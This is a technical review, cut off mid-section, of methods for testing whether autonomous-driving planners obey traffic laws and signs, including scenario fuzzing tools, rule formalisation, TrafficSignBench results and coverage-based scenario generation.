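ROMAN produced violations of all 81 formulas. The two baselines, LawBreaker and a newer tool called ABLE, both missed some clauses. At T-junctions, ROMAN's scenarios averaged 9.9 violations each, compared with 9.1 for ABLE and 4.9 for LawBreaker. At junctions between a one-way and a two-way road, the averages were much closer, at 7.2, 7.1 and 6.8.

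Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, replace the formula's margin with a measure of area. For a rule against parking within 30 feet of a stop sign, the forbidden area surrounds the sign, and the score is the share of the road within the car's immediate reach that lies in this area. Their tool adds vehicles to block the car's legal paths and moves others out of the illegal one. It made Apollo 7.0 break all ten Chinese and US rules they chose, including the parking rule.

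| Study | Software and simulator | Rules tested | Rules broken | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, LGSVL | 24 | 14 | Random generation found somewhat fewer kinds of violation |
| Chi and colleagues | Apollo 8.0, CARLA | 81 | 81 | ABLE missed up to 3 clauses per road type, LawBreaker up to 9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Apollo 7.0, LGSVL | 10 | 10 | VioHawk broke 9, ABLE 3, LawBreaker 2 |

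### Why the counts are not failure rates

At T-junctions, with the same version of Apollo, ROMAN's scenarios contained twice as many violations as LawBreaker's. Only the scenarios differed, so the average depends heavily on how the tool chooses scenarios, and it does not show that Apollo breaks ten laws every time it reaches a T-junction.

The failure rate on the road depends on how often each situation arises and how likely the car is to break the law in it. A search tests how the car behaves in different situations, but deliberately distorts how often they arise. Suppose a car runs a stop sign only when a cyclist overtakes it in the last two metres, and this happens at one stop sign in 100,000. A search that finds this weakness could fill its next hundred scenarios with overtaking cyclists. LawBreaker can also put obstacles anywhere, such as the basketball on the road and the meteorite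 on a crosswalk that Sun and colleagues mention.

LawBreaker's tests can also underestimate how often a car would break the law on real roads. They don't vary the condition of signs, so a car that missed every faded stop sign might still do well in the tests, even though it would do badly in an old neighbourhood where many signs are faded.

ROMAN's occurrence score does not solve this problem, because a language model assigns it based on documents such as penalty rules and a driver-training syllabus, not on a count of events on the road. Chi and colleagues found that four language models ranked the violations similarly, but the models could all be wrong in the same way about which violations are common.

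Estimating a violation rate would require scenarios drawn from real driving, the remedy that Menzel and colleagues discuss. A search instead provides a list of specific faults to fix. A scenario's rarity matters little for that purpose, as long as the scenario is possible and the car could have obeyed the law in it.

### When the search finds nothing

One of the rules that Liu and colleagues tested forbids driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it. When they searched for violations of each rule separately, they found none of this one in three hours of computing time. They then let the tool reuse promising scenarios from similar rules, and it found a violation about two minutes after its previous discovery. Both searches tested the same software, Apollo, against the same rule. If the team had run only the first, it might have concluded that Apollo obeys the rule.

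The zero-failure bound is not valid for a search that finds no violations. For 420 runs without a violation, it would put the upper limit on the violation rate at about 0.7%, but these runs are neither independent nor a random sample, because each round is derived from the one before. Some runs may even be near copies, since Chi and colleagues observed that LawBreaker sometimes gave another vehicle exactly the same path in different scenarios. The search also has little to guide it towards stop-sign violations if every complete halt scores +0.5.

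In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) argue that even a large library of scenarios cannot cover everything that might follow from a given scene. Their tool starts from one scene, branches wherever the ego vehicle has a choice, and checks a safety rule on every branch. In their example, the rule is that the car must not be within two seconds of a collision.

In that example, a 3-metre-long car is travelling at 5 m/s and is about to enter either of two lanes. After two seconds, its front will be 5 metres into the new lane. In the right lane, the rear of a slower car will be at 4.5 metres, so the two would overlap, violating the rule. In the left lane, the rear of the car ahead will be at 10.5 metres, so that choice is safe. A single simulated run would have shown only one of these outcomes.

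MakSafe also calculates what happens between the moments a simulator records. The speed table above has one entry per second, so a car could exceed the limit for half a second without the table showing it.

MakSafe covers more possible futures than a test does, but only those consistent with its forecast that other vehicles keep their current acceleration. Its result may therefore be wrong if one of them brakes unexpectedly. Labzhaniia and colleagues have not yet produced a machine-checked proof that the method is sound, and their examples do not include traffic signs.

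### Mistakes in translating the law

All of these results depend on the formulas being right. Some of LawBreaker's formulas are doubtful even for traffic lights, whose rules are clearer than most traffic rules.

Under the Chinese article on traffic lights, vehicles facing a green light "are allowed to pass". In LawBreaker's formula, a car near the stop line must start moving within two time steps if it has nobody to give way to, so a car that waits at a green light counts as breaking the article. Sun and colleagues describe such cases as inefficient driving. Waiting may break some other law, but it does not break this article, which only permits cars to go.

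ROMAN's results have the same problem. Chi and colleagues list five laws that, on certain types of road, only ROMAN's scenarios led Apollo to break, and one of them permits vehicles past the stop line to proceed on yellow. So at least some of the 81 "broken" laws are probably permissions that Apollo did not use.

The yellow-light formula can also require unreasonable driving. If the light is yellow and the stop line is up to 3.5 units ahead, presumably metres, the car must stop within three time steps. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop, even with emergency braking at 8 m/s². A car 3 metres from the line when the light changed could satisfy the formula only by stopping inside the junction.

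Vague words in traffic laws require similar choices, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys how researchers have dealt with them. For Germany's "sufficient distance", one team used the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how police enforce them. With that tolerance, a car doing 31 km/h in a 30 km/h zone has a robustness of +0.5 instead of −1. *Traffic Rule Checking and Validation* (Stewart, 2024) also describes choosing violation thresholds as a key difficulty in checking junction rules.

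Exceptions are harder because the law does not always list them. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to get past a stalled vehicle. Some formalisations put such exceptions in a separate layer above the basic rule, but someone still has to decide which exceptions to include. The oracle will fail careful driving if an exception is too narrow and pass careless driving if it is too broad.

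When rules conflict, a formula needs an order of priority. Maierhofer and colleagues give each German sign a number: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 3 for no sign, and 5 for driving straight ahead on a priority road. The vehicle with the higher number goes first. These numbers would not settle who goes first at an American all-way stop, where every car would have a 1 and drivers normally go in order of arrival. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank whole rules, so that a car may cross a line to avoid a collision. The traffic code may not contain this ranking, in which case whoever writes the rulebook has to decide it.

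Formulas written for one country's traffic laws may also give wrong results in another. Most US states allow a right turn on red, but some countries forbid it, so a red-light formula from one place would mark legal turns as violations or miss illegal ones in the other.

Language models speed up translation but add new errors. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules into logic. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines, which German law classes as traffic signs. The model translated 12 correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 15 when the prompt told it to describe the scene before writing the logic. In one error, it wrote that a lane was for going straight *and* turning left when the rule meant *or*. No method captured the rule that a driver must not begin overtaking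 if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

A newer model might make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4.1. But when a rule called for a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often produced a condition named "safe distance" with no number, and where the law gives no number, even a better model could only suggest one. Liu and colleagues had a related problem with GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes added irrelevant road users or gave them the wrong state when a law left the details open.

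### What an explicit formula exposes

Researchers who formalise traffic law reply that the law was already ambiguous. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* argues that nobody can monitor or verify compliance with a rule that has no precise meaning. A human examiner deciding whether a car really stopped also applies a threshold, but never has to write it down. When the threshold is written in a formula, critics can see it and propose a different one.

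The formula can also help explain a car's decision afterwards. Manas and colleagues describe systems that identify which rules conflicted and record which rule the car broke to satisfy a more important one. An investigator can then see how the system ranked those rules and dispute the ranking.

Testing against formulas only works if people who know the law can read them. *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2020) matches its formulas directly to the rules in California's driver handbook. Karimi's dissertation, *Simulation-Based Testing of the Traffic Rules Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (2025), uses first-order logic, which makes statements about objects such as cars and lanes, to make the rules easier for regulators to vet. It also ties test generation to the rules by making test cases gradually harder to pass and steering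 them towards situations not yet covered.

The doubtful traffic-light formulas support the formalisers' argument, because anyone can find the problem by comparing the printed formula with the article of the law. Yet four years after *LawBreaker*, Chi and colleagues used one of its formulas, on right turns at a red light, as their model example. That formula also turns a permission into a duty. Chi and colleagues consulted a senior traffic police officer, but to review the risk weights.

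## A benchmark of 34 traffic signs and 17 driving planners

LawBreaker and the tools that followed it found many traffic violations, but few that involved a traffic sign. TrafficSignBench, which Smirnova and colleagues published in September 2026, has 29,000 scenarios, each with one sign that the ego vehicle must obey and an automatic checker as the oracle. The team ran 17 planners on 5,800 of the scenarios. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in fewer than a tenth of runs, while a planner the team had trained on the same kind of scenario did so in nearly three quarters. Both figures depend heavily on how the team set up the comparison.

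### The signs and the roads

The rules come from the Russian traffic code, which follows the 1968 Vienna Convention on road signs. The team kept signs that impose a clear duty on drivers and left out warning and information signs. It also dropped any sign missing from Moscow's sign database, which left 34. In the six other countries the team checked, the share of these signs with an equivalent ranged from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey.

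Three of the 34 signs only end a restriction, so the team tests each together with the sign that begins it. Three others, for secondary roads, have the same legal effect and share one scenario type. That leaves 29 types in four groups:

- Priority (6 types): giving way at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks.
- Speed (4 types): maximum, minimum and area-wide limits.
- Obstacles (8 types): detours, blocked roads, and lanes reserved for buses or bicycles.
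- Routing (11 types): no-entry signs, prohibited turns, compulsory directions and one-way streets.

The team cut 26,020 pieces out of a map of Moscow and placed signs where they made sense, for example putting priority signs only at junctions. Each scenario type has 100 pieces, 80 for training planners and 20 for testing them. The team divided the pieces before placing any signs, so no piece is in both sets. It then made ten variants of each piece by changing the starting lane, route length, initial speed, traffic density and behaviour of the other drivers. The speeds and densities come from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded real driving.

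### Making the sign matter

A randomly placed sign often doesn't require a car to change how it drives. If the limit is 60 km/h and the car would have driven at 50 anyway, or if the main road is empty at a give-way sign, the car complies without responding to the sign. Counting such cases inflates a compliance rate, as it did at the two German intersections. The measure in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has the same weakness, because it divides the number of time steps at which a car breaks a rule by all the time steps in the run. If a rule applies at 10 steps out of 400 and the car breaks it at all 10, its compliance rate is still 97.5%. The paper uses the measure only to compare planners on the same scenarios, where this weakness matters little.

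Smirnova and colleagues design each scenario so that ignoring the sign leads to a violation. For routing signs, they use map sections with two routes to the same destination and put the prohibition on the shorter one, so a car that obeys the sign has to take the longer route. At give-way signs, the simulator holds back a convoy on the main road and releases it just as the ego vehicle approaches, so there is always traffic to give way to. At crosswalks, pedestrians follow preset timings. Some arrive late, and others cross in successive groups, so a car that sets off as soon as the first group has crossed could fail to yield to the next.

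This makes the test efficient, but it also means the scores don't estimate how often a car would disobey signs on the road. A real car's navigation map usually includes turn bans and one-way streets already, so its planned route seldom runs past a no-entry sign. The routing scenarios are closer to what happens when the map is out of date or a road is temporarily closed.

### The scores

The main score is the percentage of runs in which the car both obeyed the target sign and reached its destination. The overall score is the average over the 29 scenario types, so each type counts equally.

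Eight of the 17 planners are standard. Five of these are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance and speed of the car ahead. Of the other three, PPO and CaRL learned to drive by trial and error, and PlanT-2 learned by imitating an expert driver. Eight more are the same planners with extra code that enforces the rule by overriding the planner near the sign, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last is a version of PlanT-2 that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on new examples.

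All the figures below are percentages. The last five columns give the main score.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.4 | 21.0 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| IDM, best of four variants | 51.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 34.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 67.9 | 27.5 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| CaRL | 73.7 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
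| PlanT-2 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8 | 12.0 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
| PlanT-2, given the rule | 70.7 | 28.5 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| IDM, given the rule | 79.2 | 15.9 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 88.3 | 59.7 | 76.9 |
| CaRL, given the rule | 81.3 | 13.0 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest overall score. Only about 4% of its arrivals were legal, compared with about 96% for the fine-tuned PlanT-2. The fine-tuned planner did better on obstacles than any planner that was given the rule. It was weakest where it had to give way or choose a different route.

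### Why the standard planners did so badly

The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, so scores near zero would be expected. IDM cannot obey a no-entry sign, because its formula contains only speeds and distances. PlanT-2's inputs do include stop signs, traffic lights and four possible speed limits, but nothing that indicates a prohibited turn or a bus lane (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025, *PlanT 2.0*).

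Some of these planners had also learned to follow their assigned route, which the routing scenarios penalize when a sign prohibits it. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) rewarded their planner for completing its assigned route and penalized it for infractions such as speeding and running red lights. On the public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator, a run ends if the car strays more than 30 metres from its assigned route, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, so a car that took a long detour to obey a no-entry sign would fail. In TrafficSignBench, 11 of the 29 scenario types are about routing, so a planner that always takes the prohibited route cannot score above 62% overall, even if it is perfect at everything else.

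PlanT-2 was also at a disadvantage because the simulator was unfamiliar. It was trained in CARLA, where Gerstenecker and colleagues report that it completed 83.8% of the routes in a standard benchmark without an infraction. TrafficSignBench uses MetaDrive, where PlanT-2 collided in 43.3% of runs and reached its destination in only 56.1%. It therefore could not have scored above 56.1% even if it had obeyed every sign.

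So the 2.9% to 9.0% mostly reflects missing information and doesn't measure how badly these planners handle signs they know about. The result is still a reason not to take a high score on a general driving benchmark as evidence that a planner obeys signs.

### Training a planner to obey

Smirnova and colleagues collected examples of legal driving to teach PlanT-2 the rules. They ran all eight planners that had been given the rule on each of the 23,200 training scenarios, and accepted a run only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. If a planner failed, they changed the details of the scenario until it succeeded. They kept up to two successful runs per scenario, choosing mainly for speed and partly for comfort. They used about four fifths of the resulting 36,828 examples for training and the rest to monitor progress.

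They also gave PlanT-2 new inputs. One is the type of each sign, so errors in reading signs, which a later section covers, don't affect its driving. Another stores the active sign and its value after the car has passed it. The robot car's speed-limit requirements lacked this memory, which a car needs to obey a limit that covers a whole zone. The additions made the model only 0.4% larger.

Training raised the overall score from 5.9% to 72.3%. It also reduced collisions from 43.3% to 12.0% of runs and raised arrivals from 56.1% to 74.8%, so some of the gain must come from learning to drive in MetaDrive. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same examples without any sign data would have shown how much of the gain this explains, but the team reports no such comparison.

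The examples and the tests also come from the same generator. Smirnova and colleagues chose real road layouts because a planner tested on artificial ones might learn the generator's patterns instead of reading the sign. They also sensibly kept the training and test maps separate. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left the test town out of PlanT-2's training data, its score on long CARLA routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4, although the remaining data was also less varied.

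Some regularities remain on the new maps, because the same program placed the signs, timed the convoys and made the shorter route illegal in both sets. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested how much learned planners depend on such patterns. It used pairs of CARLA routes with the same location and traffic, and changed one thing in the second route, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or blocking the whole road with hay bales. The original PlanT-2 succeeded on 85.0% of the familiar routes and 58.0% of the altered ones. A rule-based driver with full information about the scene succeeded on 97.0% and 95.3%, so the altered routes were not much harder in themselves. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the fine-tuned planner, for example with a convoy that arrives late or a sign in an unusual place, so for now its 72.3% applies only to new streets with familiar kinds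 of events.

### Disobedience and bad driving

Smirnova and colleagues sorted the fine-tuned planner's 5,800 test runs by outcome:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the sign and reached the destination | 4,172 | 71.9% |
| Obeyed the sign but did not reach the destination | 1,430 | 24.7% |
| Violated the sign | 198 | 3.4% |

(The 71.9% should equal the overall score of 72.3%, because every scenario type has 200 test runs. The difference amounts to about 20 runs, and the team doesn't explain it.)

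On this count, the planner complied with the sign in 96.6% of runs, and most of its failures were driving errors. The planners that were given the rule show the same pattern, with compliance between 94.3% and 98.4% and overall scores between 64.3% and 80.0%. Developers would gain little from better sign data if a car already obeys the sign but makes other driving errors, such as hitting a kerb.

But the 1,430 runs in the middle row are weaker evidence of obedience than their label suggests. Although the checker recorded no violation in them, in some the car may have crashed or got stuck before it had a chance to break the rule. If the car would have broken the rule in all 1,430, compliance would be 71.9% instead of 96.6%. The true figure is probably much closer to 96.6%, because violations made up only 4.5% of the runs that ended in a violation or a legal arrival.

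The uncertainty is greatest for individual signs. Sign 4.1.4, which allows a driver to go only straight ahead or right, has a compliance rate of 100%. But the car collided in 37.5% of the sign's 200 runs, left the road in 28.5%, and reached the destination in only 72 runs. Those 72 runs used at most 20 maps. If variants of one map tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count 20 trials than 72. For 20 trials without a violation, the zero-failure bound on the violation rate is 14%.

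Real violations were concentrated at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the car had to deal with other people. Compliance was about 81% at each, and together they produced more than a third of all violations. Failing to give way at a crosswalk is also among the more dangerous things a car can do, so an average that treats every sign equally makes the planner look safer than it is.

### Taking the signs away

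A planner could do well in these tests by learning to drive cautiously, without using the signs. To check for this, the team ran the fine-tuned planner twice on one variant of each of the 580 test maps, once normally and once with the sign's identity removed. In the second run, the planner still received the sign as an object by the road, but not its type.

| Group | Score with signs (%) | Score without (%) | Compliance with signs (%) | Compliance without (%) |
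|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 55.5 | 12.6 | 71.4 | 18.5 |
| Speed | 96.3 | 17.5 | 98.8 | 18.8 |
| Obstacles | 83.8 | 5.6 | 89.4 | 11.9 |
| Routing | 65.6 | 23.4 | 98.2 | 50.9 |
| All | 72.8 | 15.4 | 90.3 | 28.9 |

This is the best evidence in the study that the planner uses the signs. Compliance was unchanged for only one type of sign, the crosswalk, where the car can also tell what to do from road markings and visible pedestrians.

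In the routing scenarios, the planner still complied in half the runs without knowing what the sign was. It scored 23.4%, while no standard planner had scored above 1.1%. It probably learned something about the scenarios. In these scenarios the shorter route is the forbidden one, and for signs that restrict the direction of travel, the route supplied during training ran along the forbidden branch. A planner could exploit this by leaving its assigned route whenever there is any sign beside a fork. The team reports no runs at the same fork with a sign that permits the shorter route, which would show whether the planner takes that route when it should.

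The compliance figures also have an unexplained mismatch. With the signs present, 90.3% compliance in the small set of 580 runs means about 56 violations, but the full set of 5,800 runs had only 198, so a tenth of the runs would contain more than a quarter of the violations. For crosswalks, compliance is instead higher in the small set, at 100%, than in the full set, at about 81%. The main score hardly differs between the two sets, so the drop from 72.8% to 15.4% is far too large to come from this mismatch, but the claim of 96.6% compliance is less certain.

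### Do ordinary driving scores reveal disobedience?

Smirnova and colleagues argue that general measures of driving cannot replace a test of sign compliance. To support this, they ranked the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one by overall sign score and by each of four general measures, then used rank correlation to calculate how well the rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

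The correlation with the sign score was −0.20 for Driving Score, a combined measure of progress and infractions, and −0.23 for the share of runs that reached the destination. It was −0.75 for efficiency, which measures speed relative to other traffic, and −0.93 for collision rate, so planners that crashed less also tended to do better on signs. But the correlation with collision rate was only 0.07 for routing signs, which a car can disobey without hitting anything, for example by driving the wrong way down an empty one-way street.

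Nine planners are too few to make these correlations very reliable, especially since five are versions of IDM that behave so similarly that they almost count as one. Keeping only the default version of IDM leaves five planners, whose published scores give a correlation of about −0.5 for collision rate instead of −0.93. For Driving Score, the correlation changes from −0.20 to +0.30. Neither nine-planner correlation would be a safe basis for choosing a planner.

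No standard planner had a Driving Score above 39.6 out of 100 in this benchmark, so the team's statement that planners perform poorly on signs "despite strong performance on standard evaluation metrics" is not true of these runs. The Driving Score itself appears to penalise sign violations. For every standard planner, the score is a little over half the percentage of runs that reached the destination, while for the fine-tuned planner and all those given the rule, it is about 98% or 99% of that percentage. A penalty that roughly halves the score of a run with a sign violation would produce this pattern.

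The argument is much stronger when the high scores come from other benchmarks. PlanT-2 has a Driving Score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short routes in CARLA, but obeys almost none of the signs in TrafficSignBench.

### What Bench2Drive means by "Traffic Sign"

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 44 scenarios into five skills, one of which is called "Traffic Sign". *BLUE* (2026) explains that the score for this skill is the share of its routes that the car completes successfully. But most of the "Traffic Sign" scenarios are about junctions, traffic lights and pedestrians, and only one is explicitly about a stop sign. The list of infractions does not include speeding, so a car can ignore every speed limit and still get a perfect score.

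CARLA's own leaderboard is similar. It penalizes running a stop sign, but less than any other traffic offence or collision it lists. A car that completes its route scores 80 out of 100 if its only infraction is running one stop sign, and 50 if its only infraction is hitting a pedestrian. The leaderboard does not penalize speeding or prohibited turns.

Planners now do very well on the Bench2Drive skill. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, raised an already strong model's score from 89.47 to 96.84. Their method rates possible speeds on collision risk and compliance with traffic lights and stop signs. For a stop sign, it calculates the deceleration needed to stop at the line (speed squared divided by twice the distance) and favours speeds from which the car can stop comfortably. This improves how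 cars approach a stop line. Despite its name, the score gives a buyer no evidence about whether cars obey no-entry signs or bus lanes.

### One sign at a time

TrafficSignBench covers far more signs than Bench2Drive, but it generally tests them one by one. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that they do not systematically test combinations of rules that apply at the same time. They also leave out rules that are not posted on signs, such as who goes first at some unmarked junctions.

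Single-sign tests would have missed the robot car's trouble with a stop sign in the middle of a turn, and the fine-tuned PlanT-2 could have a similar weakness. Its input for storing signs holds only one active sign and its value, but a driver may have to remember a 30 km/h zone while obeying a no-entry sign and giving way at a crosswalk. The 29,000 scenarios largely don't test whether a planner can follow several signs at once, and there are too many possible combinations to simulate them all.

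## Two ways to decide how many scenarios are enough

The 34 signs in TrafficSignBench form 561 pairs and 5,984 groups of three. Many of these would make no sense on a real road, but order can matter too. The robot car failed when a stop sign followed a left-turn sign, and the opposite order would be a separate test. Ten yes-or-no conditions in the surroundings, such as darkness, a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross, have 1,024 combinations, which would turn the 561 pairs into 574,464 cases. Adding four parameters such as speed and distance, with ten values each, would bring the total to 5.7 billion. ROMAN's simulations took 87 seconds each on average, and at that rate one computer would need almost 16,000 years to run them all.

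Testers therefore sort situations into classes, run a few scenarios from each class and report the share of classes they reached. For the same set of runs, this coverage percentage depends heavily on how they define the classes. Suppose a tester runs 20 stop-sign scenarios, all by day on dry roads, and half with crossing traffic. If the only class is "stop sign", coverage is 100%. It is still 100% if the tester splits that class into runs with and without crossing traffic. Also separating day from night reduces coverage to 50%, and then separating wet roads from dry ones reduces it to 25%.

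The number of runs is also a poor guide to whether there are enough scenarios. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest repeated those four with changes that didn't affect the ego vehicle. Random routes also tend to miss rare road layouts such as roundabouts, of which CARLA's ten built-in maps have only two.

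Two research groups have proposed more principled ways to choose scenarios. Saha's group derives classes of scenarios from the wording of each traffic rule. Li's group uses the physics of braking and accelerating to calculate the hardest situation a car could still handle, then tests situations close to it.

### STADA: every arrangement that a rule describes

Saha and colleagues start from eight rules based on Virginia's driving laws. Their tool, STADA, lists the distinct arrangements of road users that satisfy a rule's precondition, which is written in temporal logic. It then tries to create each arrangement in CARLA.

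One of the rules concerns two cars that reach an intersection together, each facing a stop sign, with the other car on the ego vehicle's right. The process goes like this:

1. STADA splits any "or" in the precondition into separate cases. "A or B" becomes "only A", "only B" and "both". This rule has no "or", so there is one case.
2. It adds road users up to a limit set by the tester, tries the possible relations between them, and discards contradictions and duplicates. With one other car, this leaves a single arrangement. A higher limit would allow others, such as two cars on the right.
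3. It finds a suitable intersection on the map and places the cars. Each relation has a numerical meaning. For example, "near" means 10 to 16 metres away.
4. It plans routes for both cars, choosing routes that are as far apart from each other as possible so that the runs differ.
5. The driving software under test drives the ego vehicle along its route. STADA controls the other car, slowing it down when it is ahead of the ego vehicle and speeding it up when it is behind, so that the two tend to meet.
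6. A checker examines the record of the run to see whether the precondition ever came true. If it did, the checker can go on to judge the ego vehicle's behaviour.

Saha and colleagues used two starting scenes for each arrangement and two sets of routes for each scene, which makes four simulations per arrangement.

Some rules have more arrangements, such as the one that applies when the ego vehicle begins to follow a moving vehicle too closely, meaning that it is behind that vehicle, in the same lane and too near. Just before that moment, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which can happen in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways. Saha and colleagues judge that four of the seven are physically possible.

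The stop-sign rule was almost impossible to test as written. Its precondition required both cars to enter the intersection in the same simulation step, which lasts a twentieth of a second, and no method produced a run where this happened. The team then relaxed "in the next step" to "at some later time", and STADA was able to meet the precondition. In its closest runs, both cars went from outside the intersection to inside it within 0.15 seconds for one driving agent and 0.40 seconds for the other.

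The relaxed version is too broad, however, because it also includes a run in which the ego vehicle arrives ten seconds before the other car and is still there when that car pulls up on its right. At an American all-way stop, the ego vehicle would normally go first because it arrived first. A tester who counts both situations as one class could mark the class as covered without testing a tie.

### What STADA reached

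The team tested two driving agents, InterFuser and TransFuser++, because they had performed best on CARLA's leaderboards among agents with public code. It compared STADA with three other ways of generating tests. One placed the same number of vehicles at random, another placed ten times as many, and the third, ScenicNL, had a language model write a scenario program from a description of the rule. Each method could use up to 80 simulations.

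Saha and colleagues measured coverage in three ways. The finest measure counts every possible arrangement. The middle one counts cases in which only one condition changes, so that no other change can mask a fault linked to that condition. The coarsest counts a rule as covered if the runs reached any of its arrangements. A range in the table means the two agents gave different results.

| Method | Arrangements (of 15) | Single changes (of 13) | Rules (of 9) |
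|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Random, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ScenicNL | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| STADA | 12 | 11 | 7 |

STADA covered more than twice as many arrangements as the best other method, and 75% more rules. It passed that method's final score after 10 to 12 simulations, less than a sixth of the number allowed.

These percentages come from small numbers. The 75% lead is a difference of three rules, one of which is the relaxed stop-sign rule that the team added after seeing that nothing could satisfy the original. Without that rule, STADA reached six of eight rules and the crowded random method reached four, a lead of 50%. The result for individual arrangements is more robust, with STADA reaching 11 of 14, against 5.

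The comparison with ScenicNL is out of date because it used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Only three of ScenicNL's eight programs compiled, so the team counted 44 of its 80 simulations as empty. A current model would very probably write programs that run, but it might still choose the wrong kind of intersection.

No method covered the rule about overtaking in the opposing lane. STADA planned routes through that lane, but both agents stayed behind the vehicle in front. A tester would have the same problem with a no-overtaking sign. A car that never overtakes will always obey the sign, so its record is no evidence that it detected it.

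The ego vehicle can spoil a test by driving differently than the tester expected, for example by arriving after the other car has gone. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controller to prevent this. It monitors the run and changes the other cars' speeds and routes, or gives one car's role to another. They tuned it on one simple driver model, then tested it on a more assertive and a more cautious version of that model. With both versions, it produced the intended encounter in all six types of scenario, while a tool that followed a fixed script did so in only one.

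Rong and colleagues also give separate scores for whether the encounter happened and how the ego vehicle handled it. Saha and colleagues report only the first. Their 80% is the share of arrangements that occurred, so an agent that ran every stop sign could have had the same coverage. They give no figures for how often InterFuser or TransFuser++ did what the law requires in those arrangements.

### The hardest case a car can still handle

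In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues avoid the billions of combinations by treating a drive as a chain of simple situations of three kinds: driving along a road with no junction in view, merging into a road or lane where others have priority, and crossing a junction. In each, the ego vehicle needs to consider at most the vehicle ahead and one arriving vehicle per approach. They argue that if the ego vehicle handles every kind of situation safely, it will also safely handle any route made up of them. The mathematical result they cite in support depends on assumptions about how the autopilot behaves.

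If the argument holds, most of the 561 pairs of signs need no tests, because the car deals with one sign and then the next. For two speed limits in a row, the team assumes that the signs are far enough apart for the car to slow down in between. But a car cannot always deal with signs one at a time, as the robot car's trouble with a stop sign in the middle of a turn shows.

Within each kind of situation, the team looks for the hardest test cases that a car could still pass. If a case is too hard, the car fails because of an accident it could not have avoided. In their 2025 paper on test methods, Li and colleagues cite an analysis of the tool AV-Fuzzer. The analysis found that other vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents the tool generated.

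A scenario that is too easy can let a bad driver pass by luck. For example, when a car merges from a side road at the same speed as a car on the main road, the two collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at the same time, so their starting distances from that point must differ by no more than ten metres. If a tester picks both distances at random between 50 and 200 metres, a car that ignores every yield sign will pass about 87% of the tests.

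To find the boundary between the two, the team first measures three properties of the car:

- B(*v*), the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*
- AT(*v*, *x*), the time it takes to cover distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*
- AV(*v*, *x*), the speed it has reached by then

For a junction with a yield sign, let *x* be the distance to the junction and *c* the length of the area in which the two paths could conflict. The other car drives at the speed limit *L*, and a stationary vehicle is waiting somewhere beyond the junction. The ego vehicle can safely go first if

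distance of the other car ≥ *L* × AT(*v*, *x* + *c*), and

distance from the junction to the stationary vehicle ≥ B(AV(*v*, *x* + *c*)).

The first condition gives the ego vehicle time to get out of the other car's way. The second leaves it enough room to stop afterwards.

Apollo, the Baidu software from the earlier section on traffic law, needs 6.1 metres to stop from 5 m/s, so the test begins 6.1 metres from the junction, where it can still wait at the sign. The conflict area is 24 metres long, so Apollo must travel about 30 metres to clear it, which takes 3.8 seconds and brings it to about 11 m/s. In that time, a car doing 80 km/h covers roughly 85 metres. From 11 m/s, Apollo needs about 20 metres to stop. The hardest case in which it can go first therefore has the other car 84.8 metres away and the stationary vehicle 20.2 metres beyond the junction. If either distance is shorter, Apollo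 should wait.

The team then ran test cases on both sides of this boundary. It started with distances 40 metres apart and added smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going.

### What the method found

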